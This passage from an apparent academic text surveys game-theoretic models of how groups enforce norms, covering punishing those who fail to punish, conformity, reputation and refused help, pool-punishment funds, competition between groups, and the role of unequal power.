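Axelrod's game lets players punish someone for sparing a defector even if they didn't see the defection themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues considered this unrealistic and required the punisher to have seen both the defection and the failure to punish it. This reduces the expected loss from sparing a defector from 162SV to 162S²V. In a fully vengeful population, sparing a defector is then the better strategy whenever S is below 0.11, compared with 0.012 in Axelrod's game.

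They tested this restriction in a version without births and deaths, where low-scoring players copy the traits of a randomly chosen player with an above-average score. The norm was in place at the end of every million-step run without the restriction, but when the restriction applied, the norm took hold at first and had collapsed by the end of every run.

Mahmoud and colleagues then replaced copying with learning from experience. Each player keeps separate tallies of its gains and losses from defecting, its losses from punishing others, and its losses from being punished for leniency. A player whose total is below the average uses these tallies to adjust its boldness and vengefulness by one level, but occasionally tries random values instead. The norm now survived in every run of a million steps, even with the restriction. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to each adjustment being small.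 One lenient player can make others slightly more lenient, but they don't copy its traits in full, and punishment soon corrects them.

The result may also be partly due to a detail of the learning rule. As written, the rule makes a below-average player more vengeful when its losses from punishing and from leniency are equal, including when both are zero. This raises vengefulness when players have nothing to learn from, which is when it drifted down in Axelrod's version. The players also still have a single trait for both kinds of punishment, so the experiment doesn't show that learning could replace the link between them.

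Networks also limit what players can see. Sobkowicz placed 2,000 players on three kinds of network, with an average of about 5 to 20 neighbours each. One linked players at random, another linked only near neighbours, and a third added a few long-distance shortcuts. The shape of the network made little difference, but the number of neighbours mattered. If each neighbour has a 20 per cent chance of catching a defector and the penalty is 20, the expected penalty is 13.4 with five neighbours and 19.8 with twenty. A defection that gains 15 is therefore worthwhile with five neighbours but not with twenty. Pockets of defectors persisted on these networks even when the penalty was well above the gain.

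In *Optimised Reputation-Based Adaptive Punishment for Limited Observability*, Mahmoud, Villatoro and colleagues went further and let only a few players see each interaction. A thousand learning players request services from one another through a network in which a few players have very many connections. Only the customer can punish a defecting provider, and only the players along the path between them can punish a lenient customer. Customers base the penalty on what they remember of the provider's past behaviour.

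In all 1,000 runs, the players became both highly vengeful and highly bold. They punished defectors and anyone who failed to punish defectors, but kept defecting themselves. Customers had seldom dealt with the same provider before, so the penalties they set were too small to cancel the gain from defecting. When customers could also ask the players along the path about the provider's record, penalties rose and boldness fell sharply. This remedy assumes that everyone reports honestly, but the victims in Ali and Miller's model sometimes had good reason not to.

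### Which of Axelrod's findings survive

Axelrod's most secure finding is that punishing defectors alone doesn't sustain the norm in his game. Exceptions come from changing the game substantially, as Sobkowicz did by letting one mutant police everybody.

Metanorms reverse this result for a time. Three independent teams rebuilt the game and found, as Axelrod had, that the norm becomes established within about 100 generations from a random start. This early success depends on heavy penalties for leniency. But the claim that the norm then lasts does not hold in general. The norm fails in between none and nearly all of the long runs, depending on how the program handles ties, mutation and reproduction.

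It is still unclear whether the two kinds of vengefulness must be linked. Prietula and Conway's runs show that the norm can last for 1,000 generations without the link, but they don't show that selection maintains the punishment of leniency over that time. A better test would be to run their version for a million generations, with a population large enough for small differences in score to affect the outcome.

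## Ways to end the chain after a few steps

In Axelrod's game, the chain of punishment had two steps, and a single trait governed both. Henrich and Boyd found endless recursion unrealistic and looked for a way to end the chain without tying its steps to one trait. The difficulty is still that nobody punishes those who fail to punish at the last step.

If the chain stops after a few steps, something other than the fear of punishment has to sustain the last level of punishment. Henrich and Boyd propose a slight tendency to copy the majority. In some other theorists' models, people punish only by refusing to help, so they gain by punishing. In others, everyone must contribute to enforcement before anyone has broken the rule.

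### A slight pull towards the majority

In Henrich and Boyd's model, each of the *n* people in a group performs or refuses the target behaviour once. A fixed number of punishment stages follows, and then the game ends. Each stage has its own independent trait. Afterwards, people revise each trait by looking at others, and they tend to copy whoever earned most and whatever is most common. Henrich and Boyd call the tendency to copy what is most common "conformist transmission", and its strength, *a*, ranges from 0 to 1.

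Suppose a share x of people punish at some step. After one round of copying, x changes by

x(1 − x)[(1 − a)D + a(2x − 1)].

D is the payoff of those who punish minus the payoff of those who don't, divided by the largest possible size of that difference, so it lies between −1 and 1. At the last step D is negative, because punishing there brings only a loss. The conformist part, a(2x − 1), is positive when more than half the people punish and close to a when nearly everyone does. A common practice therefore survives if a exceeds (1 − a) times the size of D. When D is small, a only has to be larger than about the size of D.

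Conformity cannot sustain the target behaviour by itself. Without punishment, a person who refuses always saves c, which is the largest difference possible, so D is −1 and a would have to exceed one half. Henrich and Boyd rule out values that high because conformity that strong would keep any common practice common, however bad, and prevent better ones from spreading.

Punishing idlers needs far less support, because a person who stops punishing saves only about nek when everyone else works and punishes. The largest possible difference at this step is roughly np, which is what someone loses when the whole group punishes them. The threshold for a is the ratio of these two amounts, about ek/p, so it does not depend on group size. With e = 0.02 and k/p = 0.5, the threshold is 1 per cent.

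If the chain has a second step, there is even less to save at the end of it, because an occasion to punish there requires two failures. Henrich and Boyd approximate the chance of at least one failure to work by ne, which lowers the threshold by that factor. Each further step requires one more failure, so if the chain ends at step i, the threshold is roughly

(ek/p)(ne)^(i−1).

For n = 30, the factor ne is 0.6, but the exact chance that at least one person slips is 1 − (1 − e)^n, or about 0.45, so the true threshold falls faster than it does under the approximation. For n = 200, the exact factor is about 0.98.

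| Last step of the chain | n = 30, approximate | n = 30, exact factor | n = 200, exact factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.45% | 0.98% |
| 3 | 0.36% | 0.21% | 0.97% |
| 4 | 0.22% | 0.09% | 0.95% |

Only the last step needs conformity. Once nearly everyone punishes at that step, a person who fails to punish at the step below can expect punishment from the whole group, so copying successful people favours punishing at the lower step too. The same applies to each step below that, down to work on the fence.

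At the bottom of the chain, the total penalty, np(1 − e), must still exceed c. If it falls somewhat short, conformity can make up the difference, but it has to be much stronger. In the band of 30 with p = 1, the penalty is 29.4, so for a target behaviour with c = 35, the strength of conformity, a, would have to be about 14 per cent. Henrich and Boyd suggest that this may be why people vote, wait in line and pay more tax than the expected penalty seems to justify.

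### Why extra steps do little in large groups

In a group of 200 with e = 0.02, somebody slips in nearly every round at every stage of the chain. There is almost always someone to punish, so a further step hardly reduces what a shirker saves. It would take about 40 steps to halve the threshold, whereas in the band of 30 a single extra step more than halves it. The approximate formula fails here because ne, the average number of slips, is 4, which is too large to approximate a probability. The formula would put the thresholds for the second and third steps at 4 and 16 per cent. This is why Henrich and Boyd's model needs e to be smaller than 1/n.

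Large groups can still end the chain. In the group of 200, a pull towards the majority stronger than 1 per cent sustains first-order punishment without a second step. If the pull is weaker, adding steps does not solve the problem. Henrich and Boyd conclude that any amount of conformity is enough, however small, but this is useful in practice only where the whole group often gets through a stage without a mistake. Making fewer mistakes helps much more than adding steps. With e = 0.002, the threshold for the group of 200 is 0.1 per cent at the first step, and each further step cuts it by about two thirds.

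The first-step threshold does not depend on group size, but only because the model measures every saving relative to the largest possible loss, which grows with the number of potential punishers. With k = 0.5, a person who stops punishing saves 0.3 in the band of 30 and 2 in the group of 200. If people responded to the absolute saving, a group of 200 would need a pull of about 6 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the band.

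People may not copy a practice that lowers their payoff. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (2021), a paper on people who internalise norms, calls indiscriminate copying too strong an assumption; more plausibly, conformity helps people choose between options they already know something about. Henrich and Boyd defend the assumption by arguing that people copy the majority because doing so serves them well when they choose food or a partner, and that people cannot easily tell a cooperative dilemma from other problems. The small size of the loss supports their argument, since hardly anyone would notice a difference of a few hundredths.

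It is harder to explain how people can copy a practice they rarely see. In the band of 30, an occasion for second-order punishment arises about once in five rounds when e = 0.02, and about once in 300 when e = 0.002. Members might instead infer how others would treat the lenient from how they treat idlers. But then the traits at different steps would no longer be independent, which reintroduces Axelrod's link between them.

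### Refusing help

Punishers would need no such support if punishing saved them something. In *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) consider a group whose members decide once whether to perform the target behaviour and then live together for a while. In each later period, one randomly chosen member needs help. Every other member can give up h to provide the recipient with a benefit of v, where v is greater than h.

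People called Shunners perform the target behaviour and then help anyone in good standing. A member who refused the target behaviour is in bad standing for life. A member who performed it but later fails to help someone in good standing is in bad standing until they next help. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not harm a member's own standing.

Refusing the target behaviour saves c but forfeits the group's help. Shunners can keep out people who neither contribute nor help if

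c < [(n − 1)/n] × [(1 − e)/(1 − w)] × (v − h)(1 − we).

In Panchanathan and Boyd's main example, n = 100, v = 2, h = 1, w = 0.95 and e = 0.05, which makes the right-hand side about 17.9. They set c at 5, so the rule could require over three times as much. They note that the same arrangement can sustain harmful norms.

The second-order free rider in this model performs the target behaviour and then helps everybody, including people in bad standing, losing h each time a Shunner would have refused. Mistakes therefore help Shunners, whereas they hurt ordinary punishers, because every lapse gives Shunners a chance to save h. If nobody ever lapsed, Shunners and second-order free riders would earn the same. Each refusal still leaves the group worse off by v − h.

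Fowler (2005), in *Second-order free-riding problem solved?*, objected that the model leaves out people who receive help but don't give it. In a simplified version that includes them, cooperation breaks down. Panchanathan and Boyd published a reply. Under the rules of their 2004 model, a member who performs the target behaviour but never helps would lose good standing at the first refusal. On the figures above, this person could expect about 1.9 from the others' help, compared with a Shunner's net gain of 17.9 from mutual aid. Fowler's objection is stronger for a group that remembers who performed the target behaviour but not who helped other members.

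People can also leave the work of keeping such records to others. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2016), in *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment*, start from the finding that people who avoid the effort of monitoring can easily destabilise a system that works by withholding help. They propose checking beforehand who has contributed to the monitoring and giving everyone else a bad reputation, so that those who help selectively refuse to help them.

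How the group judges people who help an outcast also matters. One solution in *Two ways to overcome the three social dilemmas of indirect reciprocity* treats helping a disreputable person as good, which allows second-order free riders to invade. Reputation in a smaller group can also undermine reputation in a larger one, according to Schnell and Muthukrishna (2024) in *Indirect reciprocity undermines indirect reciprocity destabilizing large-scale cooperation*. For example, an idler has little to fear from the rest of the band if his cousins keep feeding him.

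Panchanathan and Boyd stress two limits. First, everyone must know everyone's record, and their analysis does not cover what happens when members disagree about who did what. Second, Shunners cannot spread from small numbers among people who already help each other but ignore the target behaviour. These people see nothing wrong with their own conduct, so when the Shunners refuse to help them, they conclude that the Shunners are behaving badly and stop helping them.

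### When punishing does better than refusing

Refusing help can fail where reputations are unreliable. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009) let a donor help a recipient, do nothing, or punish, in which case the donor loses k and the recipient loses p. Everyone shares the same opinion of each person, good or bad, but each new judgement is wrong with probability m. They checked 576 combinations of social norms and rules of action, and found that two rules that prescribe helping good people can be stable. Under one, donors refuse to help bad people, and under the other, they punish them.

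The norms that sustain punishment all assign a bad reputation to anyone who does nothing, even when the recipient is bad. Leniency is thus an offence, as it is among moralists. With q = 1 − 2m as the measure of reliability, the conditions for stability are:

- refusing help: q > h/v
- punishing: q > the larger of h and k, divided by (v + p)

Punishment can survive with less reliable reputations because someone with a bad reputation loses p as well as v. But when judgements are often wrong, many of the people punished are innocent, and each punishment also lowers the punisher's payoff. The following figures are for v = 2, h = 1, k = 0.5 and p = 2.

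| Share of judgements that are wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 25% | Refusing help is stable and gives the highest average payoff |
| 25% to 28.6% | Punishing gives the highest average payoff of any stable rule |
| 28.6% to 37.5% | Punishing is stable, but universal defection would leave people better off |
| Above 37.5% | Only universal defection is stable |

If p rises to 2.5, punishing is not the best stable rule at any error rate. Harsher punishment deters more, but it also takes more from people who have done nothing wrong.

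This result is about wrong information. Kim and Murase (2025) study missing information in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* and reach a more favourable conclusion about punishment. When observers miss some actions and leave the actor's reputation unchanged, the conditions for cooperation stay the same, because reputations change less often but last proportionately longer. Cooperation is harder to sustain when a recipient's reputation is sometimes unknown. Full cooperation then requires people to help recipients whose reputations they don't know, so a bad reputation harms its holder only when others know about it.

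If recognition happens with probability f, refusing help deters defection when fv > h, and punishment deters it when f(v + p) > h. With v = 2, h = 1 and p = 2, people must recognise a recipient's record more than half the time for refusal to work, but only more than a quarter of the time for punishment to work. Using punishment to get this wider range does not reduce average payoffs, because Kim and Murase assume that wrong judgements are extremely rare, so almost everyone is in good standing and hardly anyone is punished. The two studies therefore don't conflict, since punishment helps when people know too little about each other for refusal to deter defection, but wastes a good deal when much of what they know is false.

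### Exposing people who would not enforce

Enforcers who punish offenders or refuse to help them have the same weakness as moralists. When nobody breaks the rule by mistake, people who would let an offender off can spread by chance. Two models from 2026 fix this weakness in different ways.

In *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection*, Sasaki and Uchida (2026) combine three habits in one strategy: helping people of good reputation, passing on help just received, and punishing people of bad reputation. Anyone who helps a person of bad reputation without having just received help gets a bad reputation too, and becomes a target for punishment. If the population starts with enough of these enforcers, it settles into a stable mixture of enforcers and outright defectors. Without punishment, the enforcers' share would be (v − 2h)/(v − h), or half the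 population if v = 3 and h = 1. Punishment raises this share and, if efficient enough, also raises average payoffs.

The remaining defectors protect the enforcers because people who help everyone also help defectors, which ruins the helpers' reputations and exposes them to punishment. Without defectors, these indiscriminate helpers would look the same as enforcers. Sasaki and Uchida also subtract a small amount from the enforcers' payoff for the effort of remembering and judging. This deduction destroys cooperation when enforcers lack the habit of passing on help, but the mixture survives it when they have that habit. Sasaki and Uchida assume that reputations are public and free of error, the conditions under which Ohtsuki and his co-authors found punishment least useful.

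In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), players know each other's strategies, so they can tell who would tolerate an offence before one happens. Some players take from anyone whose strategy is to share with defectors, even when no defectors remain. Unconditional cooperators then do worse than conditional ones and cannot spread by random drift. But this penalises the most generous players. A rival strategy protects them by taking from anyone who takes from them, so each norm punishes behaviour that the other requires.

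### A fund paid in advance

People cannot normally read each other's strategies, but they can see who has paid into a fund. The band might hire a guard before the building season and ask all 30 members for a share of the wage. Anyone who plans to leave enforcement to others then reveals it immediately by not paying, even if everyone later works. Theorists call this pool punishment, as opposed to peer punishment, in which individuals punish offenders themselves.

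*Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares the two in groups of five drawn from a population of 100. A contribution of 1 to the joint project produces 3, which the other four members share. Pool punishers also pay 0.7 into the fund beforehand. Each pool punisher adds 0.7 to the fine on every idler and, in one version, on everyone who contributed to the project but not to the fund. People can also stay out of the project and earn 1.

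If all five work and pay, each ends up with 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. A member who works but doesn't pay saves 0.7 and loses 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 in fines. One who does neither saves 1.7 and loses the same 2.8. Refusing to pay is therefore unprofitable in the same way as refusing to work, and no further step is needed for the members themselves.

When successful strategies spread fast and people rarely experiment, the long-run results depend heavily on whether second-order free riders are fined. Pool punishers make up only a seventh of the population without this fine, but all of it with the fine. If peer punishers are also present, they make up about 95 per cent of the population when there is no such fine, although cooperation breaks down from time to time and has to recover. With the fine, pool punishers replace them completely. This makes people poorer, because peer punishers earn nearly 2 when everyone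 cooperates, whereas pool punishers must pay 0.7 into their fund even when there is no one to punish.

If participation is compulsory, the population ends up defecting instead. When people can stay out, they abandon projects full of defectors, cooperation starts again among the few who return, and each new start gives a punishment fund another chance to form. Schoenmakers, Hilbe and colleagues (2014), in *Sanctions as honest signals*, also found that a punishment fund needs both second-order fines and the freedom to opt out, unless contributing to the fund acts as a signal to would-be offenders. In very large populations even this freedom is seldom enough, but Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015), in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment for maintaining public goods*, show that a temporary fund for rewarding cooperators can help a punishment fund form.

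*Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (Perc, 2012) examines how large the fine for not funding punishment must be, using a model where players on a grid imitate neighbours who do better. Punishers pay 1 into a common fund, idlers pay a full fine, and people who work without paying into the fund pay a reduced fine. When the reduced fine was half the full one, the outcome switched at a full fine of 2, where the reduced fine equals the payment into the fund. The non-payers eliminated the punishers at a full fine of 1.99, and the reverse happened at 2.01.

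With no non-payers left, the fund takes in 1 from each punisher and spends one full fine on each idler, so at a fine of just over 1 it breaks even with nearly half the population idle. Perc concludes that second-order free riders threaten a fund more than defectors do. The sharp threshold, however, follows almost directly from the model's assumption that everyone who owes a fine is fined, whether or not the fund can afford to collect it. A single punisher therefore does better than a non-payer as soon as the fine is large enough, even though a real fund with one subscriber could not fine anybody.

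*Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* tested experimentally whether the order in which a fund punishes people matters. When resources were scarce, fining non-payers first was critical. Most people then paid, and enough money remained to punish the idlers. If the fund fined idlers first, it got too little support to punish them. When resources were abundant, the order made no difference. In *An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012), most participants chose the fund over punishing in person when second-order free riders were also punished, although they had to pay for the fund even when nobody defected.

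The fund shifts the duty to punish from members to the guard. Sigmund and his co-authors leave open who makes sure that the guard fines non-payers instead of taking bribes or sleeping. *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) also sets this problem aside, by having an outside institution fine people who overuse a resource, so members have no enforcement to shirk. In *Evolutionary dynamics in state-feedback public goods games with peer punishment*, Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2025) keep enforcement among the members and find that feedback from the state of the game only partly relieves second-order free riding, and only under certain conditions.

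### Choosing between the endings

| Ending | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the majority | People copy common behaviour despite a small loss, and can tell what is common at the last step | Where the pull is weaker than ek/p and somebody slips at nearly every stage |
| Refusing help | Members need each other's help for a long time and agree on everyone's record | Where records are wrong or disputed, or a smaller circle keeps helping the offender |
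| A prepaid fund | Members can see who has paid, and the fund fines those who haven't | Where nobody can opt out while the fund is forming, money is short, or the guard shirks |

For a band of 30 whose members know each other well, refusing help looks like the easiest of these to sustain, since nobody has to accept a loss in order to punish. A fund is better suited to a town of several thousand, where members can't follow everyone's record and somebody is always making a mistake, but a list of who has paid is easy to keep.

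The endings also differ in how well they can sustain a harmful custom. The benefit of the target behaviour does not affect the thresholds for conformity or the condition for Shunners. If members of the five-person group cannot leave, it does not affect the fines either, because each member compares a saving of 1.7 with a loss of 2.8 whatever the project yields. But people can leave in Sigmund's model, and they would do so if working and paying brought them less than the 1 they can earn alone. A voluntary fund can therefore enforce only rules that leave its members better off than they would be outside, unless the group later stops them from leaving.

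## How a group comes to enforce one rule and not another

When nearly everyone in a group follows a recursive rule, each member does best to follow it too. This doesn't explain how punishers become common in the first place, since a lone moralist loses heavily and converts nobody. Nor does it explain why a group ends up with one rule and not another, when a duty to build the fence and a duty to keep smoky fires burning can both be stable. The two questions are connected, because some of the ways punishers could become common work only for rules that benefit the people who enforce them, while others could establish almost any rule.

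### Punishers who wait for company

In the 2010 model by Boyd and colleagues, punishers learn how many others are willing to punish before they act. Groups of 18 form at random and stay together for 25 rounds on average. At the start, punishers signal that they are willing to punish, which lowers their payoff enough to make bluffing unprofitable. They then work and punish only if at least τ others have signalled. Otherwise they rest and lose only the payoff they gave up to signal. Non-punishers rest until someone punishes them and work from then on.

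Punishers also lose less when they act together. If m of them punish one idler, each loses k/m², so even their combined loss falls as m rises. The figures below use one person's work as the unit (c = 1), with b = 4, an error rate of 0.1, and k, p and the signal each set to 1.5. Boyd and colleagues analyse a case with these proportions.

| | One punisher acting alone | Each of four punishers |
|---|---|---|
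| Loss from punishing idlers in the first round | 25.5 | 1.3 |
| Loss from punishing accidental lapses in each later round | 2.6 | about 0.2 |
| Gain from cooperation in each later round | 2.7 | 2.7 |

A lone punisher would recover only a small part of the first-round loss before the group broke up, whereas four punishers recover their losses within two more rounds.

A punisher does better than a non-punisher only in a group with exactly τ + 1 punishers, where all punishment would end if one of them stopped. If there are fewer, signalling achieves nothing, and if there are more, any one punisher could stop and still benefit from the others' cooperation, as in the band where five punishers were enough and there were 20. The population therefore settles into a mixture of punishers and non-punishers, if punishers can get established.

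Among unrelated people, punishers can't spread when they are rare, because a rare punisher nearly always has no other punisher in the group to signal to. But with a relatedness of 0.07, a rough average for foraging groups, punishers with a threshold of one, two or three can spread from very small numbers when b is 4, though not when b is 2. At a threshold of three, groups get about two thirds of the gains that higher thresholds would bring. The result also holds in groups of 72, and with lower relatedness if cooperation is somewhat more productive.

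Second-order free riders do invade this mixture. They work whenever enough others have signalled, but they never punish. They replace the non-punishers, while the punishers' share hardly changes. Punishers and free riders then coexist without anyone punishing those who fail to punish.

Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, objects that counting signals is a poor model of how people coordinate. He gives the example of Cephu, an Mbuti hunter in central Africa who secretly moved his net ahead of the others' to catch more game. By the time he returned to camp, the other families had agreed together on how to treat him. They suggested that he hunt elsewhere, which would have meant starvation, and he gave up his meat. A few hours later he was singing with everyone else. Cofnas concludes that people first agreed on rules and enforced them together, and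 that any inherited disposition to punish came later. One incident among living foragers can't establish that order, but it shows people settling what counts as an offence and who will act on it before anyone takes a risk.

### Punishing now and then

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* leaves punishment uncoordinated but lets agents punish only some of the time. The simulated groups have 5 to 25 members. Each agent inherits two independent probabilities, one of cooperating unprompted and one of punishing any given free rider. Agents remember who has punished them and always cooperate when one of those punishers is in their group. A cooperator gives up 1 and provides a benefit of b to every member, including itself. Punishing lowers the punisher's payoff by 1 and the target's by 0.9, so an agent can't gain an advantage over its target by punishing out of spite.

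If b is 0.8, a punisher who turns one free rider into a worker has recovered the loss after two more rounds together. Once the free rider has started working, further punishers add nothing, so selection favours only a little punishment. In groups of 20 with b at 0.8, agents ended up punishing about 10 per cent of free riders, yet the cooperation rate reached 90 per cent or more. Even if each of 24 others punishes with a probability of only 10 per cent, a free rider has just an 8 per cent chance of escaping them all. When the agents could not remember who had punished them, punishment turned no free riders into workers and almost disappeared.

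The simulation shows that punishers needn't respond to every offence, but its assumptions make cooperation much easier to sustain than in the fence example. At the fence, a contribution produced 3 in total, or 0.1 for each of 30 people. In the simulation, with 20 members and b at 0.8, a contribution produces 16 in total and returns 0.8 to the contributor, so refusing saves only 0.2. The benefit to each member also stays the same as the simulated group grows, whereas in the fence example it shrinks.

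### People who demand what they don't do

In both of those models, punishers gain because they share in what others produce, so a harmful rule could not start that way. Korman and Vacus (2021), in *On the Role of Hypocrisy in Escaping the Tragedy of the Commons*, remove this benefit, so that players gain nothing when others cooperate, and find another way for a rule to start.

In the model, players are connected in a network and respond to their neighbours. A player can be a cooperator, a defector or a hypocrite, who does just enough to look like a cooperator and presses others to cooperate. Cooperators and hypocrites both put pressure on their neighbours, and they put more on known defectors than on hypocrites. In one example where each player has four neighbours, a player loses the following amounts.

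| Neighbours who press | Defector | Hypocrite | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1 |

Pressure from one neighbour is enough to turn a defector into a hypocrite, who still defects but presses others to cooperate. Once all four neighbours apply pressure, a person does best by cooperating. In simulations that began with 99 per cent defectors, hypocrisy rose to a peak and then fell, and nearly everyone ended up cooperating. Without the option of hypocrisy, the simulations remained stuck in defection.

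The pressure on hypocrites has to be moderate. In the example, each pressing neighbour takes 0.25 from a hypocrite. If each took 0.35, defecting would be better than hypocrisy from the start, so nothing would spread. If each took only 0.15, a hypocrite with four pressing neighbours would lose 0.8, and nobody would go on to cooperate.

In a second version, pressing others is a burden, and players also press neighbours who fail to press. This strategy is close to the moralistic one, but it spreads from a tiny minority if two conditions hold. One neighbour's penalty for not pressing must exceed the burden of pressing, and all neighbours' combined penalties for not cooperating must exceed the burden of cooperating.

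A lone moralist failed under similar conditions because punishing 29 people took 29 times as much effort as punishing one. Korman and Vacus assume that putting pressure on neighbours takes a fixed amount of effort, however many need it. This assumption suits a disapproving attitude or a sign in the window better than a beating. Where it holds, the mechanism would spread a wasteful custom as readily as a useful one, since it does not depend on the behaviour's value to others.

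### When groups compete

If chance gives different groups different rules, competition between groups may decide which rules survive. The best-known model of this process is the 2003 simulation by Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson. It starts with 128 groups, one full of punishers and 127 full of defectors. In each period, people compare their earnings with someone else's and tend to copy whoever earned more.

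| Quantity | Usual value |
|---|---|
| Cost of contributing | 0.2 |
| Loss to a defector if everyone else punishes | 0.8 |
| Loss to a punisher if everyone else defects | 0.2 |
| Chance that someone who means to contribute fails to | 0.02 |
| Chance that a person compares themselves with an outsider | 0.01 |
| Chance that a person switches strategy at random | 0.01 |
| Chance per period that two paired groups fight | 0.015 |

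When two groups fight, the winner replaces the loser. Groups with the same share of defectors are equally likely to win, but a group with 2 per cent defectors beats one made up entirely of defectors 99 times in 100.

Without punishment, fighting between groups kept cooperation common only when groups were small. With punishment, a good deal of cooperation survived in groups of around a hundred people. At that size, occasional fights can make up for the small disadvantage of punishing when defectors are rare, but not for the larger disadvantage of contributing when nobody punishes. A contributor earns 0.2 less than an unpunished defector, however many others contribute. A punisher earns less than a non-punishing contributor by 0.2 times the share of defectors, which is 0.004 when 2 per cent defect.

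Unlike the disadvantage at the fence, that loss of 0.004 stays the same in large groups, because the simulation makes punishers lose less from each act of punishment as the group grows. The punishers also never punish leniency, so competition between groups, rather than further steps of punishment, has to keep punishment going.

Competition between groups can spread better rules more easily when groups already enforce their rules recursively, because the rules are not breaking down within each group. *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour* treats such competition as necessary for explaining why helpful norms prevail over harmful ones. The competition need not involve killing. In *Model 11*, a tutorial that re-creates the 2003 simulation, the members of a defeated group can disband and join the winners.

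Conquest is the clearest case. Singh, Wrangham and Glowacki (2017), in *Self-Interest and the Design of Rules*, give the example of the Chinese state of Qin, where the statesman Shang Yang's reforms mobilised enough resources for Qin to dominate its neighbours and unify China. Groups can also grow by attracting members. Cofnas describes an experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people chose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group that allowed punishment and one that didn't. Most began in the group without punishment, watched contributions collapse and moved to the other. Cofnas doubts that the result reveals much about early humans, because they could rarely leave a band to escape its rules and could discuss which rules to have.

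Imitation may be quicker than either. The Irakia Awa of New Guinea adopted the pig-rearing practices of their more prosperous neighbours, the Fore, after a council of senior men decided on the change. In some models, by contrast, individuals copy successful outsiders one at a time. As Cofnas points out, Cephu could not have excused himself by saying he followed another band's rules about meat. When a group punishes people for breaking its rule, imitation works best if the whole group switches together.

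There is some evidence that competition between groups affects punishment directly. Rebers and Koopmans (2012), in *Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition*, found that people punished defectors in their own group more when it was competing with another. The increase came entirely from participants tying their own punishment more closely to how much they expected others to punish. Boyd and colleagues had modelled this kind of conditional punishment in 2010.

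Migration can weaken all these forms of competition. If newcomers keep bringing their old habits, groups grow alike, and competition between them no longer favours one rule over another. Recursive punishment offers some protection, because newcomers who keep their old habits do worse. In the band of 30 where a person does better as a moralist if at least 14 others are moralists, the band could take in 15 people who refuse to work or punish, and each of them would still do better to conform, but if it took in a sixteenth, they would do better not to.

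A greater difficulty is that groups replace one another slowly. In the 2003 simulation, a group lasts about 133 periods on average before another replaces it. In 1995 Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of warfare in New Guinea to estimate how often real groups broke up, and concluded that a beneficial custom would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread by group replacement. This could explain slow changes in how societies organise themselves, but not a custom that spreads within a lifetime.

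### Rules that suit the powerful

Most of these models treat members of a group as equals. Singh and colleagues argue that a group's rules largely reflect the preferences of the members best able to enforce them. Like Smith, they doubt that people enforce a rule regardless of how it affects them. They also object to the assumption in Boyd and Richerson's model that everyone can punish equally well. If people enforce the rules that benefit them, the distribution of power narrows the range of rules that a group is likely to have.

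The rules on merchant and pirate ships reflected who held power. The owners of merchant ships hired captains whom the law allowed to use force, and the rules favoured the captains. Pirates owned their ships jointly and no law gave any one man that right, and their rules were more democratic. Rules also change when power changes hands. Under the Incas, a labour tax in Peru supported the king and the priests but also provided labour for public works. The Spanish turned it into a demand that communities send a seventh of their adult men to the mines.

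Singh and colleagues chose these cases because they fit the hypothesis, so the cases can't show how often it holds. They also cite somewhat stronger evidence from a comparison of 19 Polynesian societies. In the societies where rulers used force most freely against their own people, the rules gave chiefs more food, and commoners lost their property rights.

A powerful member can also start enforcing a rule without allies. In the band of 30 with c = 5, suppose a chief can take 6 from anyone he punishes instead of 1. Refusing then saves a member 5 but loses him 5.9 on average, so the chief can make everyone comply. Punishing 29 refusers in the first round reduces his payoff by 14.5. If the rule requires each of them to give him goods worth 1, he gets 29 in every later round. He can also demand that they punish one another, and once they do, the rule may continue after he is gone.

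*Hypocrisy and Corruption*, a model of how social control evolves, produced a similar contrast. A selfish minority kept everyone else altruistic when power was very unequal, while the whole group did the punishing when power was more equal.

Unequal power can also block the spread of better rules. Singh and colleagues cite an argument that Tsar Nicholas I kept factories and railways out of Russia because he feared that workers gathered in cities would organise against him. Bad rules can spread by imitation if they benefit the people who decide on them. Legislatures in the American South, for example, copied segregation laws from one another and added measures of their own.

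Cofnas also thinks that power decides which rules prevail, but he is more hopeful about early humans. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, he argues that coalitions of the majority have controlled foraging bands for about 250,000 years and have deliberately imposed rules for the common good. Boehm found records of executions in 24 of 50 foraging bands, mostly for intimidating the group, but also for theft and failing to share meat. On this account, groups had useful rules because their members knew what they wanted, and competition between groups mattered much less.

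This explains the choice of a rule better than it explains the punishment. Agreement reduces the risk to each punisher, as in the 2010 model, but members of the majority can still leave the punishing to others.

### Leaving a harmful rule

As in Akerlof's caste economy, people can escape a harmful rule if enough of them defy it together. In the camp with the smoky fires, suppose some of the 30 people stop tending fires and stop punishing, while the rest keep doing both. When everyone obeys, each person's payoff is −20. If no one makes mistakes, each rebel's payoff depends on how many others rebel.

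| Number of rebels | Payoff to each rebel |
|---|---|
| 1 | −43.5 |
| 10 | −30 |
| 16 | −21 |
| 17 | −19.5 |
| 30 | 0 |

Sixteen rebels would fail, but 17 are slightly better off than before, even though 13 people punish them in every round. Each of those 13 would now do better by joining the rebels, so the rule collapses.

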